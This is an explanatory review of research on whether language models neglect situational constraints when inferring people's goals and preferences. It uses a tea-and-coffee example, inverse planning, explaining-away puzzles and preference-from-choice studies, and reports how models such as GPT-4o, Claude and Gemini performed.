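# Whether language models overlook constraints when inferring people's goals

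## What it means to explain a choice by its constraints

People infer what others want from what they do. Psychologists consider this skill part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to others and use them to explain behaviour. An action depends on both what a person wants and what the circumstances allow. A well-known mistake is to overlook the circumstances and infer wishes that the action doesn't support. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make such inferences when they guess what a user wants or explain why a character in a story did something. Researchers have begun to test whether the models take the circumstances into account.

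A colleague pours herself a cup of tea in the office kitchen. Before seeing this, an observer who knew nothing about her tastes thought she was equally likely to prefer tea or coffee. How much her choice should change the observer's opinion depends on whether coffee was also available.

Suppose a full coffee pot stands next to the kettle. Someone who prefers tea would take tea nine times in ten, and someone who prefers coffee would take tea one time in ten. The numbers 0.9 and 0.1 are likelihoods, the probabilities of the observed action if each preference were the true one. The observer started with equal odds, so after she takes tea, the probability that she prefers it is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.9. Statisticians call this updated probability the posterior.

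If the coffee pot is empty, a coffee-drinker who wants something hot can only have tea. Coffee-drinkers and tea-drinkers then both take tea with probability 0.9 and otherwise go without. After seeing someone take tea, the observer's posterior probability that the person prefers tea is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9), or 0.5, the same as the prior. If the nearest coffee is a ten-minute walk away, some coffee-drinkers will make the walk, but more will settle for tea. If they take tea with probability 0.6, the posterior is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6.

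| Where the coffee is | Chance of taking tea if she prefers tea | Chance of taking tea if she prefers coffee | Posterior for preferring tea | Answer of an observer who neglects the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the kettle | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Nowhere, the pot is empty | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A ten-minute walk away | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The empty pot and the long walk are situational constraints, meaning circumstances that limit or bias a choice. The last column shows constraint neglect, which is inferring a goal or preference from an action as if the action were unconstrained. An observer who makes this mistake is still right in the first row, where the choice is free, so a test made up only of free choices can't reveal the mistake.

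A goal here is what a person is trying to bring about in the observed episode, while a preference is a lasting ranking of options. The colleague with the empty pot plainly had the goal of getting a cup of tea, and an observer would be right to infer it. But a choice reveals a preference only when the person had more than one option. "She wanted tea" can describe either a goal or a preference, and this ambiguity causes a good deal of confusion about what a model has inferred.

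### Inverse planning

The arithmetic of the tea example is a small case of a general method. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, proposed it as an account of how people read goals from behaviour, and wrote the central step as Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The left side is the posterior. The first factor on the right is the likelihood, and the second is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone has acted. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to." To get the posterior, the observer multiplies likelihood by prior for every candidate goal, then divides each product by their sum so that the results add up to one.

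Inverse planning infers a person's goal from their actions and surroundings, the reverse of ordinary planning, which chooses actions to suit a goal and surroundings. The observer lists the goals the person might have, works out what a sensible person with each goal would do in these surroundings, and shifts belief towards the goals whose predicted behaviour resembles what the person did. Baker and colleagues compare this with vision, where the brain solves a graphics problem in reverse by recovering a scene from an image.

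Baker and colleagues assume that people are "sensible" in that they usually, but not always, choose the easier route to what they want. Random actions would carry no information about people's goals, and if people always took the single best action, one stray step would rule a goal out for good. A parameter called β sets how reliably they choose the easier route. A high β makes the predicted behaviour nearly deterministic, while a low β spreads probability over detours and slips. In the kitchen example, the 0.1 chance that a coffee-drinker takes tea with a full pot at hand allows for slips and whims.

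For choices among options, psychologists often use a rule due to Duncan Luce, which Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, state as follows. If option j has total utility U_j for the chooser, then

P(choosing j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k)

where the sum runs over the options on offer. Better options get higher probability, and none gets certainty unless it is alone. That exception matters. When only one option exists, the sum in the denominator has a single term, identical to the numerator, and the probability is 1 whatever the utility. A person who loves the option and a person who barely tolerates it behave identically, so the observer's beliefs about them stay where they were. (The tea example has 0.9 in place of 1 because the colleague can also leave without a drink. Only the ratio of the two likelihoods affects the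 posterior, and the ratio is 1 in either case.)

The posterior also depends on how much noise the observer expects in people's choices. If the colleague's habits were less regular, with likelihoods of 0.7 and 0.3, a free choice of tea would justify a posterior of only 0.7. Some evidence suggests that language models expect too little noise. Liu and colleagues asked several models to predict which of two gambles people would pick. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, wrote out its reasoning first, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's real choices had a correlation of 0.48 with that rule. An observer who expected people to follow the rule so closely would infer too much from free choices, which is a separate error from neglecting constraints.

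### How constraints enter the likelihood

In Bayes' rule for goals, the likelihood is the probability of an action given the environment and a hypothesis about the person. A constraint affects the inference mainly by changing that probability for each hypothesis. Four kinds of constraint recur in the research.

*Unavailability* is the simplest kind of constraint, and the empty pot is an example. Removing an option shifts its probability to the remaining options, so people with different preferences end up acting alike. In Baker and colleagues' formula, the prior over goals also depends on the environment, because a person can only be heading for a goal that exists there. But a person can still prefer coffee when the pot is empty. An observer who ruled out that preference because there was no coffee would wrongly become certain that the colleague prefers tea.

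Some constraints leave an option available but make it less attractive, as a ten-minute walk to get coffee does. Choosing something else is then weaker evidence of a preference, but it is still evidence. *How barriers become invisible* (Amemiya, Heyman and Walker, 2024) points out that a child who takes a toy from a low shelf, leaving another on a shelf that is hard to reach, may like both toys equally and have taken the one that was easier to reach. This kind of constraint can also strengthen an inference. A colleague who walks ten minutes for coffee gives better evidence of preferring it than one who fills a cup from the pot beside her, because hardly anyone who prefers tea would go to the trouble.

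An *obstacle* changes which path is sensible. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving across a floor plan towards one of three lettered goals. Goal A was in the upper right corner and goal B in the lower right, with a wall rising from the bottom edge between the dot and both of them. When the wall was solid, a dot that went up and around it was on roughly the shortest route to either A or B, and viewers rated the two about equally likely. When the wall had a gap, viewers who saw the same movement rated B less likely. A dot bound for B would have gone through the gap. The viewers' judgments therefore depended on whether the dot could have taken another route, as well as on how it moved.

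*Ignorance* differs from the other constraints because nothing in the room need be missing or hard to get. Suppose there is a full pot of coffee in the next room and the colleague doesn't know about it. If she prefers coffee, she behaves exactly as she would if there were none, and the posterior for tea is 0.5. Now suppose the pot beside the kettle is empty but she believes it is full, and she pours tea without trying it. A coffee-drinker would have reached for the pot, so the likelihoods are 0.9 and 0.1 again. The observer can conclude with a probability of 0.9 that she prefers tea, even though she could not have had coffee. When a constraint works through a person's understanding, what matters is the situation as that person sees it. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) illustrates this with a senator who gives a speech for abortion rights to a women's organisation. The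 audience explains why she gave it, unless she mistakenly thinks she is addressing Catholic priests.

Often the observer doesn't know what the other person knew, so the likelihood is averaged over what they might have known. If there is an even chance that the colleague knew about the coffee next door, and fetching it is no trouble, a coffee-drinker takes tea with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, and the posterior for tea is about 0.64. Baker and colleagues built their model for people who see everything, and only sketched the planning needed for people who are partly informed.

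Evidence from people suggests that an observer who can account for one kind of constraint may not account for others. *Young children infer preferences from a single action* (2016) reports experiments in which someone took the worse of two toys under a physical constraint, in ignorance, or under a social rule about ownership. Five- and six-year-olds allowed for the physical constraint and the social rule but had difficulty seeing why ignorance mattered. Adults allowed for the physical constraint and ignorance but not for the social rule. The researchers concluded that sensitivity to constraints rests on several specific notions rather than a general one. If language models are similarly uneven, a good score on scenarios with empty shelves is weak evidence that a model will also do well on scenarios with false beliefs.

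### Options that a person passed over

Tests often mix constraint neglect with a near opposite, which is ignoring a passed-over option, something the person saw and could have taken but left. When the colleague takes tea beside a full pot, the coffee is a passed-over option. Leaving it is evidence that she didn't want it, and this is the only reason the posterior rises to 0.9. An observer who ignored the coffee would stay at 0.5.

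In both cases the observer has the wrong set of options in mind. Constraint neglect adds an option the person never had, or underestimates how hard one was to take, so the observer becomes too confident about what the person wants. An observer who ignores a passed-over option leaves out an alternative the person had and turned down, and ends up less confident than the choice warrants. The two errors also need different remedies. Telling a model to be more careful about inferring preferences from actions might correct constraint neglect but make the model worse at learning from the options people turn down.

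*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of household scenes, includes questions that test for different mistakes. In one example, a woman named Emily walks past a wine glass on a kitchen table and goes on searching. The model must decide whether she has been trying to get a wine glass or a cupcake. The answer is the cupcake, because she could have taken the glass. A model that answers "wine glass" has misjudged her goal, but it hasn't neglected a constraint, since nothing stopped her. In another type of question, a man walks towards a cabinet that contains a water glass, and the question includes the premise that he doesn't think there is one inside. This tests whether a model allows for ignorance. A single accuracy figure over both types can't show which of the two mistakes a model makes.

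### Two uses of the word "discounting"

The psychological term "discounting" can mislead. Gilbert and Malone trace the discounting principle to Harold Kelley, a founder of attribution theory, the study of how people explain behaviour. Under this principle, an observer should not attribute an action to a person's disposition when the situation is enough to produce it. Kelley's later wording, quoted in Pirok's *Two Sources of Influence Related to the Use of the Discounting Principle* (1983), applies to causes of any kind, so an observer should give any one cause a smaller role when others are present. Discounting in this sense is correct, and in the empty-pot example it lowers the observer's estimate from 0.9 to 0.5.

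The worry about language models is that they discount the situation. Some psychologists also use "discount" in this sense. *Stereotypes Decrease Children's Tendency to Acknowledge Constraints on Choice* describes children as discounting constraints when they treat a constrained choice as evidence of a preference, just as they would a free one. Most of its 246 participants did this when the choice fitted a stereotype, such as a girl playing with a doll. "Constraint neglect" is a clearer term, because "the model discounts" could describe a sound inference or an error, depending on what is discounted. Adults are prone to constraint neglect too, and *Reconsidering the 'bias' in 'the correspondence bias'* calls the tendency one of the best-known results in psychology.

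### What a clean test needs

A model that answers "impossible to tell" to every question about preferences would pass a test that used only the empty coffee pot, and a model that always names the chosen item would pass one that used only the full pot. A tester therefore needs to compare the model's inferences in two scenarios with the same action and wording, one with the constraint and one without. A good observer's answers differ between the two, and the size of the difference measures sensitivity to the constraint. This difference is easier to interpret than either answer alone. Whatever level of noise one assumes in human choice, tea taken freely is stronger evidence of a preference than tea taken because the coffee was far away, which is stronger evidence than tea taken when the kitchen had nothing else.

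Social psychologists arrived at this design in the 1960s. Edward Jones and Victor Harris gave students essays for or against Fidel Castro and told them either that the writer had picked the side or that a debate coach had assigned it. They then measured how strongly the students thought the writer believed the essay's position. Gilbert and Malone note that a coach's instruction changes the rewards for each side but leaves the writer free to refuse, so some small inference from an assigned essay might be justified. The same complication applies to tests on machines. Amemiya and colleagues' study of toy choices avoids this problem by using a physical constraint. In their story, a teacher tells a girl named Bailey that she has to pick one toy. She takes a boat, and a plane sits either beside it or on a shelf that she can't reach. Children are asked whether Bailey likes the boat more than the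 plane, and "no" and "I don't know" are both acceptable answers.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) applies a paired design to language models, comparing what they infer about an agent's taste in food when a Japanese restaurant is open and when it is closed. But such a pair changes two things at once, because closing the restaurant imposes a constraint, while opening it makes Japanese food something the agent could have chosen but didn't.

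In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, people preferred 26 Tenits over 28 Tanas. Giving up two units to have Tenits suggests that they like Tenits. In another version, people preferred 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, which the larger amount is enough to explain. The models then chose between a sure sum in one currency and a lottery that paid out in either. They leaned towards the currency that people had chosen, about as strongly when the larger amount explained the choice as when it didn't. In its written answers, GPT-4o attributed the choice to a liking for the currency in every session.

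Yechiam and Tarabeih show that the models responded alike to informative and uninformative choices. This is probably constraint neglect in part, but both versions of the prompt opened by telling the model that people tend to treat the two currencies differently, and both used the word "prefer". A careful human reader might also infer a preference from that wording. In addition, the main measure was what the models chose for themselves, which is only indirect evidence of what they believed about other people. Determining how much the phrasing contributed would require a version with neutral verbs.

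Showing the same observer both versions of a scenario can make the constraint easier to notice. Amemiya and colleagues found that children were more likely to allow for a constraint after they had watched two other children choose freely, because the contrast drew attention to it. A language model that reads both kitchen scenarios in one conversation may get the same help, so a tester who wants to know how it handles an isolated case should start a fresh session for each version.

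A tester can ask for a prediction instead of asking about preferences, which avoids words like "want" and "prefer" that a model may interpret differently from the tester. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, used their model to predict how an agent will act when the constraints change. In the kitchen example, the tester can ask what the colleague will drink tomorrow, when the pot is full. If she chose tea freely today, the probability that she takes tea again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If she took tea when the pot was empty, it is 0.5. An observer who neglects the constraint predicts 0.82 in both cases.

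### Noticing, using and weighing

A model can wrongly answer 0.9 for the kitchen with the empty pot for more than one reason. Gilbert and Malone classify people's errors by the step at which they occur, and much of their classification also applies to models.

The model may have overlooked the constraint. Perhaps the story mentioned the empty pot three paragraphs earlier, or the video showed it in only one frame, and nothing marked it as important. A person unaware of the constraint couldn't be expected to correct for it.

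A model may also register a constraint but not use it. People do this too. In a study by Amemiya and colleagues, children aged 5 to 12 correctly answered a check question about which toys were available or within reach in 99% of trials. But on the first constrained choice they saw, only 38% drew the right inference when the other toy was hard to reach, and only 27% did when there was no other toy. To count as right, a child had to decline to infer a preference and give the constraint as the reason, though scoring the inference alone gave the same overall pattern. Gilbert and Malone describe a study in which observers watched a silent film of a nervous woman, with subtitles giving the topics she had to discuss, some of them embarrassing. Those asked to memorise the topics were the least likely to take them into account when judging how anxious a person she was. So a comprehension check, which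 many tests of language models include, shows that the model has the information, but not whether the information affects its answer.

The last ability is giving a constraint the right weight. With coffee ten minutes away, the answer should be 0.6. A model that gives 0.8 has used the constraint but given it too little weight, and one that gives 0.5 has treated coffee as unavailable when it was only inconvenient to get. Gilbert and Malone stress that people err in both directions. In one experiment they cite, observers gave a watchful supervisor so much credit for an employee's honest work that they underrated the employee's honesty.

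Noticing constraints, using them and weighing them require different tests. A tester can check whether a model notices constraints by leaving them in the background, and whether it can use them by stating them outright and seeing if the inference changes. To test weighing, the tester needs constraints of different strengths, such as a short walk and a long one, and a standard for the right answer. The standard can come from a calculation like the one for the kitchen, which depends on assumed likelihoods, or from the judgments of human participants, who neglect constraints themselves.

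## Explaining away in short causal puzzles

The simplest way to test whether a model can use a constraint is to state it plainly. Psychologists have long done something similar with short causal puzzles, in which one effect has two possible causes. Dettki (2025), in *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models*, gives the well-known example of a burglar alarm that either a burglary or an earthquake can set off. Hearing the alarm makes both more likely. Learning that there was an earthquake then makes a burglary less likely, because the earthquake is enough to explain the alarm. Explaining away means lowering belief in one possible cause of an effect after learning that another occurred.

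Researchers draw the structure as C1 → E ← C2 and call it a collider because the arrows from the two causes meet at the effect. Either cause can produce the effect on its own, and the presence of one doesn't make the other more or less likely. A choice made under a constraint has much the same structure. For example, a colleague's choice of tea could be caused by a preference for tea or by an empty coffee pot.

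Dettki measures explaining away with a single number:

EA = P(C1 | E, not C2) − P(C1 | E, C2)

Explaining away (EA) is the probability of one cause when the effect occurred without the other cause, minus its probability when the other cause was also present. For the full and empty coffee pots, EA is 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4. An observer who neglects the constraint has an EA of 0. A negative EA means learning of one cause raised the observer's belief in the other.

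These puzzles are more like the ten-minute walk than the empty pot. C1 and C2 together make the effect more likely than either does alone, so the effect remains slight evidence for C1 even when C2 is present.

### How people answer

The psychologists Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann published the human data in 2017. They tested 48 undergraduates at New York University, using cover stories from economics, meteorology and sociology, fields they expected the students to know little about. In one sociology version, high urbanisation causes high socio-economic mobility because big cities offer many opportunities, and low interest in religion also causes it because people without religious restraint pursue wealth. Other students learned the reverse, such as that high urbanisation causes *low* mobility, so that prior opinions about cities would cancel out.

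After learning this material, the students answered 11 questions on a scale from 0 to 100, with a diagram of the causes still on the screen. In three questions, they rated how likely the effect was, given the causes. In two, they rated how likely one cause was, given only the other. In three, they rated how likely a cause was when the effect had occurred, and in the other three, when it hadn't. EA comes from two of the questions, on how likely low interest in religion is in a society with high mobility when urbanisation is low and when it is high.

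The students' EA was about 0.1, or ten points on the scale. There is no correct value to compare this with, because Rehder and Waldmann didn't state how common or how powerful the causes were. But according to *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020), studies usually find that people do explain away, though less than the causal structure predicts.

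The students also made a mistake that can't be justified by any assumption about the strength of the causes. When they knew nothing about the effect, they rated one cause as more likely if the other was present, although the two were supposed to be independent. This tendency to assume that causes occur together works against explaining away and may be part of the reason their EA was so low. The answer slider may also have contributed, because it started at 50, which could have kept answers near the middle of the scale.

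People's judgments also depend on what they learn about the other cause. In *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, Fischhoff and Shaklee (1977) found that the mere presence of a second possible cause didn't change people's estimates of how likely the first was to have influenced an event. People lowered their estimates only when they learned that the second cause had definitely contributed. By analogy, "the coffee pot was empty" might not change someone's view of the colleague's tastes, while "she took tea because the coffee pot was empty" would. Rehder and Waldmann's puzzles give only the weaker kind of information, that a cause is present.

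### Language models on the same puzzles

In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzles to four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini Pro. Each prompt contained the background, the causal links, the observations and one question, and the model had to reply with only a number. GPT-4o explained away most strongly, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then the students.

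Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 wrongly rated a cause as *more* likely when the other cause was present. They also linked the two causes more strongly than the students did when the effect was unknown. They seem to have answered by association, as if high mobility, big cities and weak religion each made the others more likely. An observer who reasoned this way in the kitchen would become more confident that the colleague prefers tea after learning that the coffee pot was empty.

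Newer models mostly do better. Dettki (2025) reports in *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, a larger study with the same human baseline, that 27 of 30 models had an EA above zero and that 24 exceeded the human figure, which she puts at 0.09. The count of 30 may overstate the number of models. The ranking in Dettki's thesis, which covers the same experiment, has 29 model entries and the students as the thirtieth. Those 29 entries represent 21 different models, because GPT-5 and its two smaller versions appear once for each level of reasoning effort.

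Five entries ranked below the students, all of them small or old models: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-3.5. OpenAI's o3-mini ranked first, followed by GPT-4o. The newest models in the ranking date from August 2025.

*Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) also tested more than 20 models and reached the same conclusion. Most models explained away more strongly than people and, unlike people, treated the causes as independent. All these studies use the same 48 students, the same puzzles and many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate experiments would be.

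A model might also give good answers by drawing on what it knows about cities and social mobility instead of using the links in the prompt. In the four-model study, Dettki and colleagues estimated from the answers how strong each model took the two causes to be. The two strengths differed by at least 0.45 on average for every model, compared with 0.12 for the students, which is some evidence that the models were using what they knew about the subject.

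The later studies tested this more directly by replacing the variables' names with random strings, so that "high u8jzPde0Ig" causes "weak epfJBd0Kh8". Most models reasoned about as well as before. Prior knowledge may therefore shift the numbers a model gives, but explaining away doesn't seem to depend on it. Dettki adds that companies may have trained some models on meaningless variables like these, which outsiders can't check.

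### Allowing for causes that nobody mentioned

A higher EA isn't always better. To see why, it helps to look at the formula that Dettki and her co-authors fitted to the answers in the larger studies, known as a leaky noisy-OR:

P(E | C1, C2) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m1)^C1 (1 − m2)^C2

C1 and C2 equal 1 when the cause is present and 0 when it is absent. The strengths m1 and m2 are the chances that each cause, when present, brings about the effect. The "leak" b is the chance that the effect occurs when neither cause is present, and it represents all the background factors the puzzle leaves out. The effect fails to occur only if these factors and every cause that is present fail to produce it. The formula multiplies those chances of failure and subtracts the result from 1.

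Bayes' rule then gives the answer to each question. If p is the prior probability of C1, the first term of EA is

P(C1 | E, not C2) = p[1 − (1 − b)(1 − m1)] / (p[1 − (1 − b)(1 − m1)] + (1 − p)b)

The fitting procedure searches for the values of b, m1, m2 and p that bring the formula's predictions closest to a model's answers. The table gives two invented worked examples. In both, the two causes are equally strong and each has a prior probability of 0.5.

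| Leak b | Strength of each cause | Belief in C1 when C2 is absent | Belief in C1 when C2 is present | EA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.09 |

The two reasoners nearly agree when C2 is present, so almost all of the difference in EA comes from the case where C2 is absent. In that case, the reasoner with a low leak is almost certain of C1, because it is the only explanation left. The reasoner with a high leak is less certain, because something unmentioned may have produced the effect.

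Dettki found fitted leaks of 0 to 0.1 and strengths of 0.75 to 0.99 in the models that explained away strongly and kept the causes independent. Models that explained away weakly or linked the causes had leaks of 0.15 to 0.62 and strengths of 0.25 to 0.82. Subtracting the leak from the average strength gives a rough measure of how far a reasoner treats the listed causes as the only ones. The students scored about 0.45. Most models scored higher, so they allowed less for unlisted causes than the students did. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the maximum of 1.

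This may be reasonable, because the prompts didn't say whether to consider unmentioned causes, as Dettki and colleagues acknowledge, and a reader who takes the text for a logic puzzle could assume that the list of causes is complete. But it would be a bad assumption about people. In the kitchen example, the leak is the 0.1 chance that a coffee-drinker takes tea even when the coffee pot is full. An observer who sets that chance near zero expects too little noise in people's choices, as GPT-4o did with Liu and colleagues' gambles. The models could therefore score higher than people on EA partly because they are overconfident about what someone will choose when nothing constrains the choice.

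The formula describes most models well. When Dettki fitted it to ten of the eleven questions and predicted the one left out, repeating this for each question, it accounted for about 94% of the variation in the students' answers and up to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A good fit shows that the answers are consistent with one another, but many different internal processes could produce the same answers. Dettki takes the fits, together with the models' stable answers across different versions of the puzzles, as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash carry out "genuine causal computations". This is an inference from behaviour, since Google publishes neither the models' inner workings nor their training data.

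### Irrelevant text and written reasoning

Real descriptions of what people do contain many details unrelated to why they did it. The larger studies imitated this by adding irrelevant sentences to the prompts. In one weather puzzle, for example, an explanation of how ozone lowers humidity is followed immediately by a remark about interest rates and retirement. Other versions added blocks of lorem ipsum, the dummy Latin used as placeholder text.

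The extra text weakened explaining away in many models and made their answers less consistent. Chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, largely reversed both effects. Dettki and colleagues tested every combination of familiar or random names, clean or padded prompts, and direct or reasoned answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's results barely changed. They had no human answers to the padded prompts, so it is unknown whether the extra text would have distracted the students too.

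Written reasoning also helped on the clean puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite explained away only when it reasoned before answering, and in Dettki's thesis every model had a positive EA with chain of thought. The models that improved were mainly those that had done badly. GPT-4o and o3-mini, which were already at the top, explained away slightly less when they wrote out their reasoning. A poor direct answer from a weaker model evidently doesn't mean that the model can't make the inference. It also doesn't show whether the model overlooked the second cause or failed to use it.

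### From ozone to motives

These prompts contain much of the information an observer would normally have to work out. Each one names both causes, gives the direction of their effects and states that either can produce the effect independently. When a question depends on the alternative cause, the prompt also states whether that cause was present. Even the padded prompts are only about 500 tokens long, or roughly a page. A model that explains away in these puzzles can still miss a constraint embedded in a story.

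The puzzles are also about subjects such as air pressure and trade deficits, which have no wishes or beliefs, so they can't test whether a model understands how a high price, a missing option, ignorance or a mistaken belief changes what a person does. The high scores show that most recent models can use an alternative cause once someone has named it. Asking the same 11 questions about a taste for tea and an empty coffee pot would directly test how much of that ability carries over to reasoning about people.

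## Inferring preferences from what was on offer

Suppose a woman takes a bag of candy that contains a black piece. To judge how much she likes black candy, we need to know what else was in that bag and what was in the bags she didn't take. We also need some idea of how tastes lead to choices, whereas explaining away in the ozone puzzles requires no knowledge of people.

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested how people infer someone's preferences from their choices. They gave 85 students at Carnegie Mellon University 47 cards, each showing a choice someone had made from one to five options. For 43 of the students, the options were bags of candy. The chosen bag always contained an item called X, and the students ordered the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for X. They could rank cards as equal. The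 other 42 students saw choices among sets of electric shocks to different parts of the body, and ordered the cards by how well the person seemed to tolerate shock X.

The person ends up with X on every card, so an observer who considered only the outcome would have to rank all 47 cards as equal. A sensible ordering has to depend on the other options on offer.

### Working out one case

Luce's rule formalizes these judgments. It sets the probability of taking a bag to exp(U) for that bag divided by the sum of exp(U) over all the bags on offer, where U is the total value of a bag's items to the chooser.

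Suppose X is worth either 0 or 2 to the woman, with equal probability, and every other item is worth 1. She takes a bag that contains only X and leaves one that contains only A. If X is worth 2 to her, she makes this choice with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or 0.73. If X is worth 0, the probability is e⁰ / (e⁰ + e¹), or 0.27. The posterior probability that X is worth 2 is therefore 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27), or 0.73.

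Now suppose the bag she leaves contains both A and B and is worth 2. Her choice has probability 0.50 if X is worth 2 and 0.12 if X is worth 0, so the posterior rises to 0.81. Someone who likes X is less likely to make this choice than the previous one, but the choice is stronger evidence of liking X because someone who doesn't like X would rarely make it. If X is the only option, both probabilities are 1 and the posterior stays at 0.50.

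| Bag taken | Bag left | Chance of the choice if X is worth 2 | Chance if X is worth 0 | Posterior that X is worth 2 | Average place in the students' order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | None | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 6.3 |
| X, A | X, B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 11.3 |
| X, A, B, C | D | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 12.6 |
| X | A | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 30.5 |
| X | A, B | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 37.8 |

The last column shows how the students in Jern and colleagues' candy group ranked each choice, from 1 (weakest evidence) to 47 (strongest). Their ranking closely follows the posteriors, even though nobody told them what any candy was worth.

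Jern and colleagues ran the same calculation for all 47 choices, with a wide range of possible values for every item. They compared the resulting order with the students' order using rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.98 for candies and 0.90 for shocks.

Five of the cards showed a single option, and the candy group ranked these lowest, with average ranks between 4.2 and 6.3. So when adults can easily see that a choice was forced, they treat it as very weak evidence. Another eight cards were just as uninformative because every bag contained X, but the students ranked them slightly higher, at 10.3 to 12.3. Jern and colleagues suggest that a single bag makes it obvious that the person had no choice.

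Some of the reasoning reverses when the options are shocks instead of candies. Almost anyone would take one shock to avoid two, so this choice reveals little about how bad that one shock is. If shock X is worth either 0 or −2 and every other shock is worth −1, taking X instead of A and B together gives a posterior probability of only 0.64 that X is worth 0. Taking X and A together to avoid B gives 0.81. The students agreed with one another less about shocks than about candies.

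People could also be using rules of thumb, such as counting the items left behind. Jern and colleagues tested this with a regression on ten features of the choices. For candies, the regression did worse than their model even with all ten features, but for shocks, two features were enough for it to do better. So the evidence that people work backwards from a model of how others choose is stronger for candies than for shocks.

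### Five language models in 2024

Liu and colleagues gave this task to five models in April and May 2024. GPT-4 Turbo couldn't produce a valid ranking of all 47 choices, so they showed each model two choices at a time and asked which more strongly suggested that the person liked the target item. They did this for all 1,081 pairs and ranked the choices by how often the model picked each one. They also shuffled the colours of the candies and the order of the bags, which made it harder for a model to repeat published results from memory.

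The table gives each model's rank correlation with the people in the original experiment. "Direct" means the model answered without writing out any reasoning first.

| Model | Candies, chain of thought | Candies, direct | Shocks, chain of thought | Shocks, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
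| Llama 3 70B | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.17 |

All five models did much better with chain of thought, but with it, all five did worse on shocks than on the other cases. Newer models have since replaced them, so the scores describe the models of 2024. Leading models now usually reason before they answer, so the chain-of-thought scores are the better guide to how they might do.

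The five single-option choices test constraint neglect most directly, but Liu and colleagues report no separate score for them. The overall correlation still limits how badly a model can have ranked them. Without ties, rank correlation equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n³ − n), where n is the number of choices and d is the difference between each choice's two ranks. With 47 choices and a correlation of 0.97, the squared differences add up to only about 520.

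Suppose GPT-4o put the other 42 choices in the same order as people and moved the five forced choices up as a block. When it reasoned about candies, its correlation with people allows a move of only about eight places, to just above the choices with X in every bag, so it must have treated forced choices as weak evidence on the whole. The same calculation allows a move of about 19 places for shocks with chain of thought and 32 for candies without it, so those correlations don't show whether GPT-4o treated forced choices as weak evidence.

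When GPT-4o answered directly, it may have used how surprising each choice was as a shortcut. A choice is surprising if its probability is low when averaged over all the tastes a person might have. GPT-4o's ranking for candies had a correlation of 0.77 with surprise, compared with 0.65 with people's ranking. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may fall back on surprise when they can't reason before answering.

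Ranking by surprise gives the right answer for forced choices, because taking the only bag is never surprising. It fails when every bag contains X. Someone's choice among four such bags had only a one-in-four chance on average, but it gives no evidence about whether they want X. A model that used this shortcut could pass a test that offers only one bag and still misunderstand why the options matter.

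The prompts also made forced choices easy to recognise by stating that people had to take one of the bags and that someone with only one bag had no choice. Showing two choices together may also have helped, as it did for the children in Amemiya and colleagues' study. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can use a constraint that is pointed out to it, but not whether it would notice one by itself.

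### Expecting people to choose too well

An observer can rank the 47 choices correctly and still draw conclusions that are too strong or too weak. After seeing X chosen over A, one observer might give a posterior of 0.73 and another 0.95, yet both could rank the choices almost identically. The posterior depends on how reliably each observer expects people to take the option they value most.

Liu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's predictions assume near-perfect choice, using 9,831 gambling problems that were each answered by at least 15 people. When the model reasoned before predicting people's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of taking the higher average payoff, compared with 0.48 for people's real choices. When it predicted without reasoning, the correlation was only 0.28, so the assumption appeared when the model reasoned.

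The comparison between 0.94 and 0.48 somewhat overstates the problem. GPT-4o had to name one gamble for each problem, while the human figure comes from the share of people who chose each gamble. If 60% of people take the better gamble, a good forecaster names that gamble every time and so appears to assume that people are perfectly rational. But Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for the percentage of people who would take each gamble, and its answers still correlated at 0.85 with the average-payoff rule.

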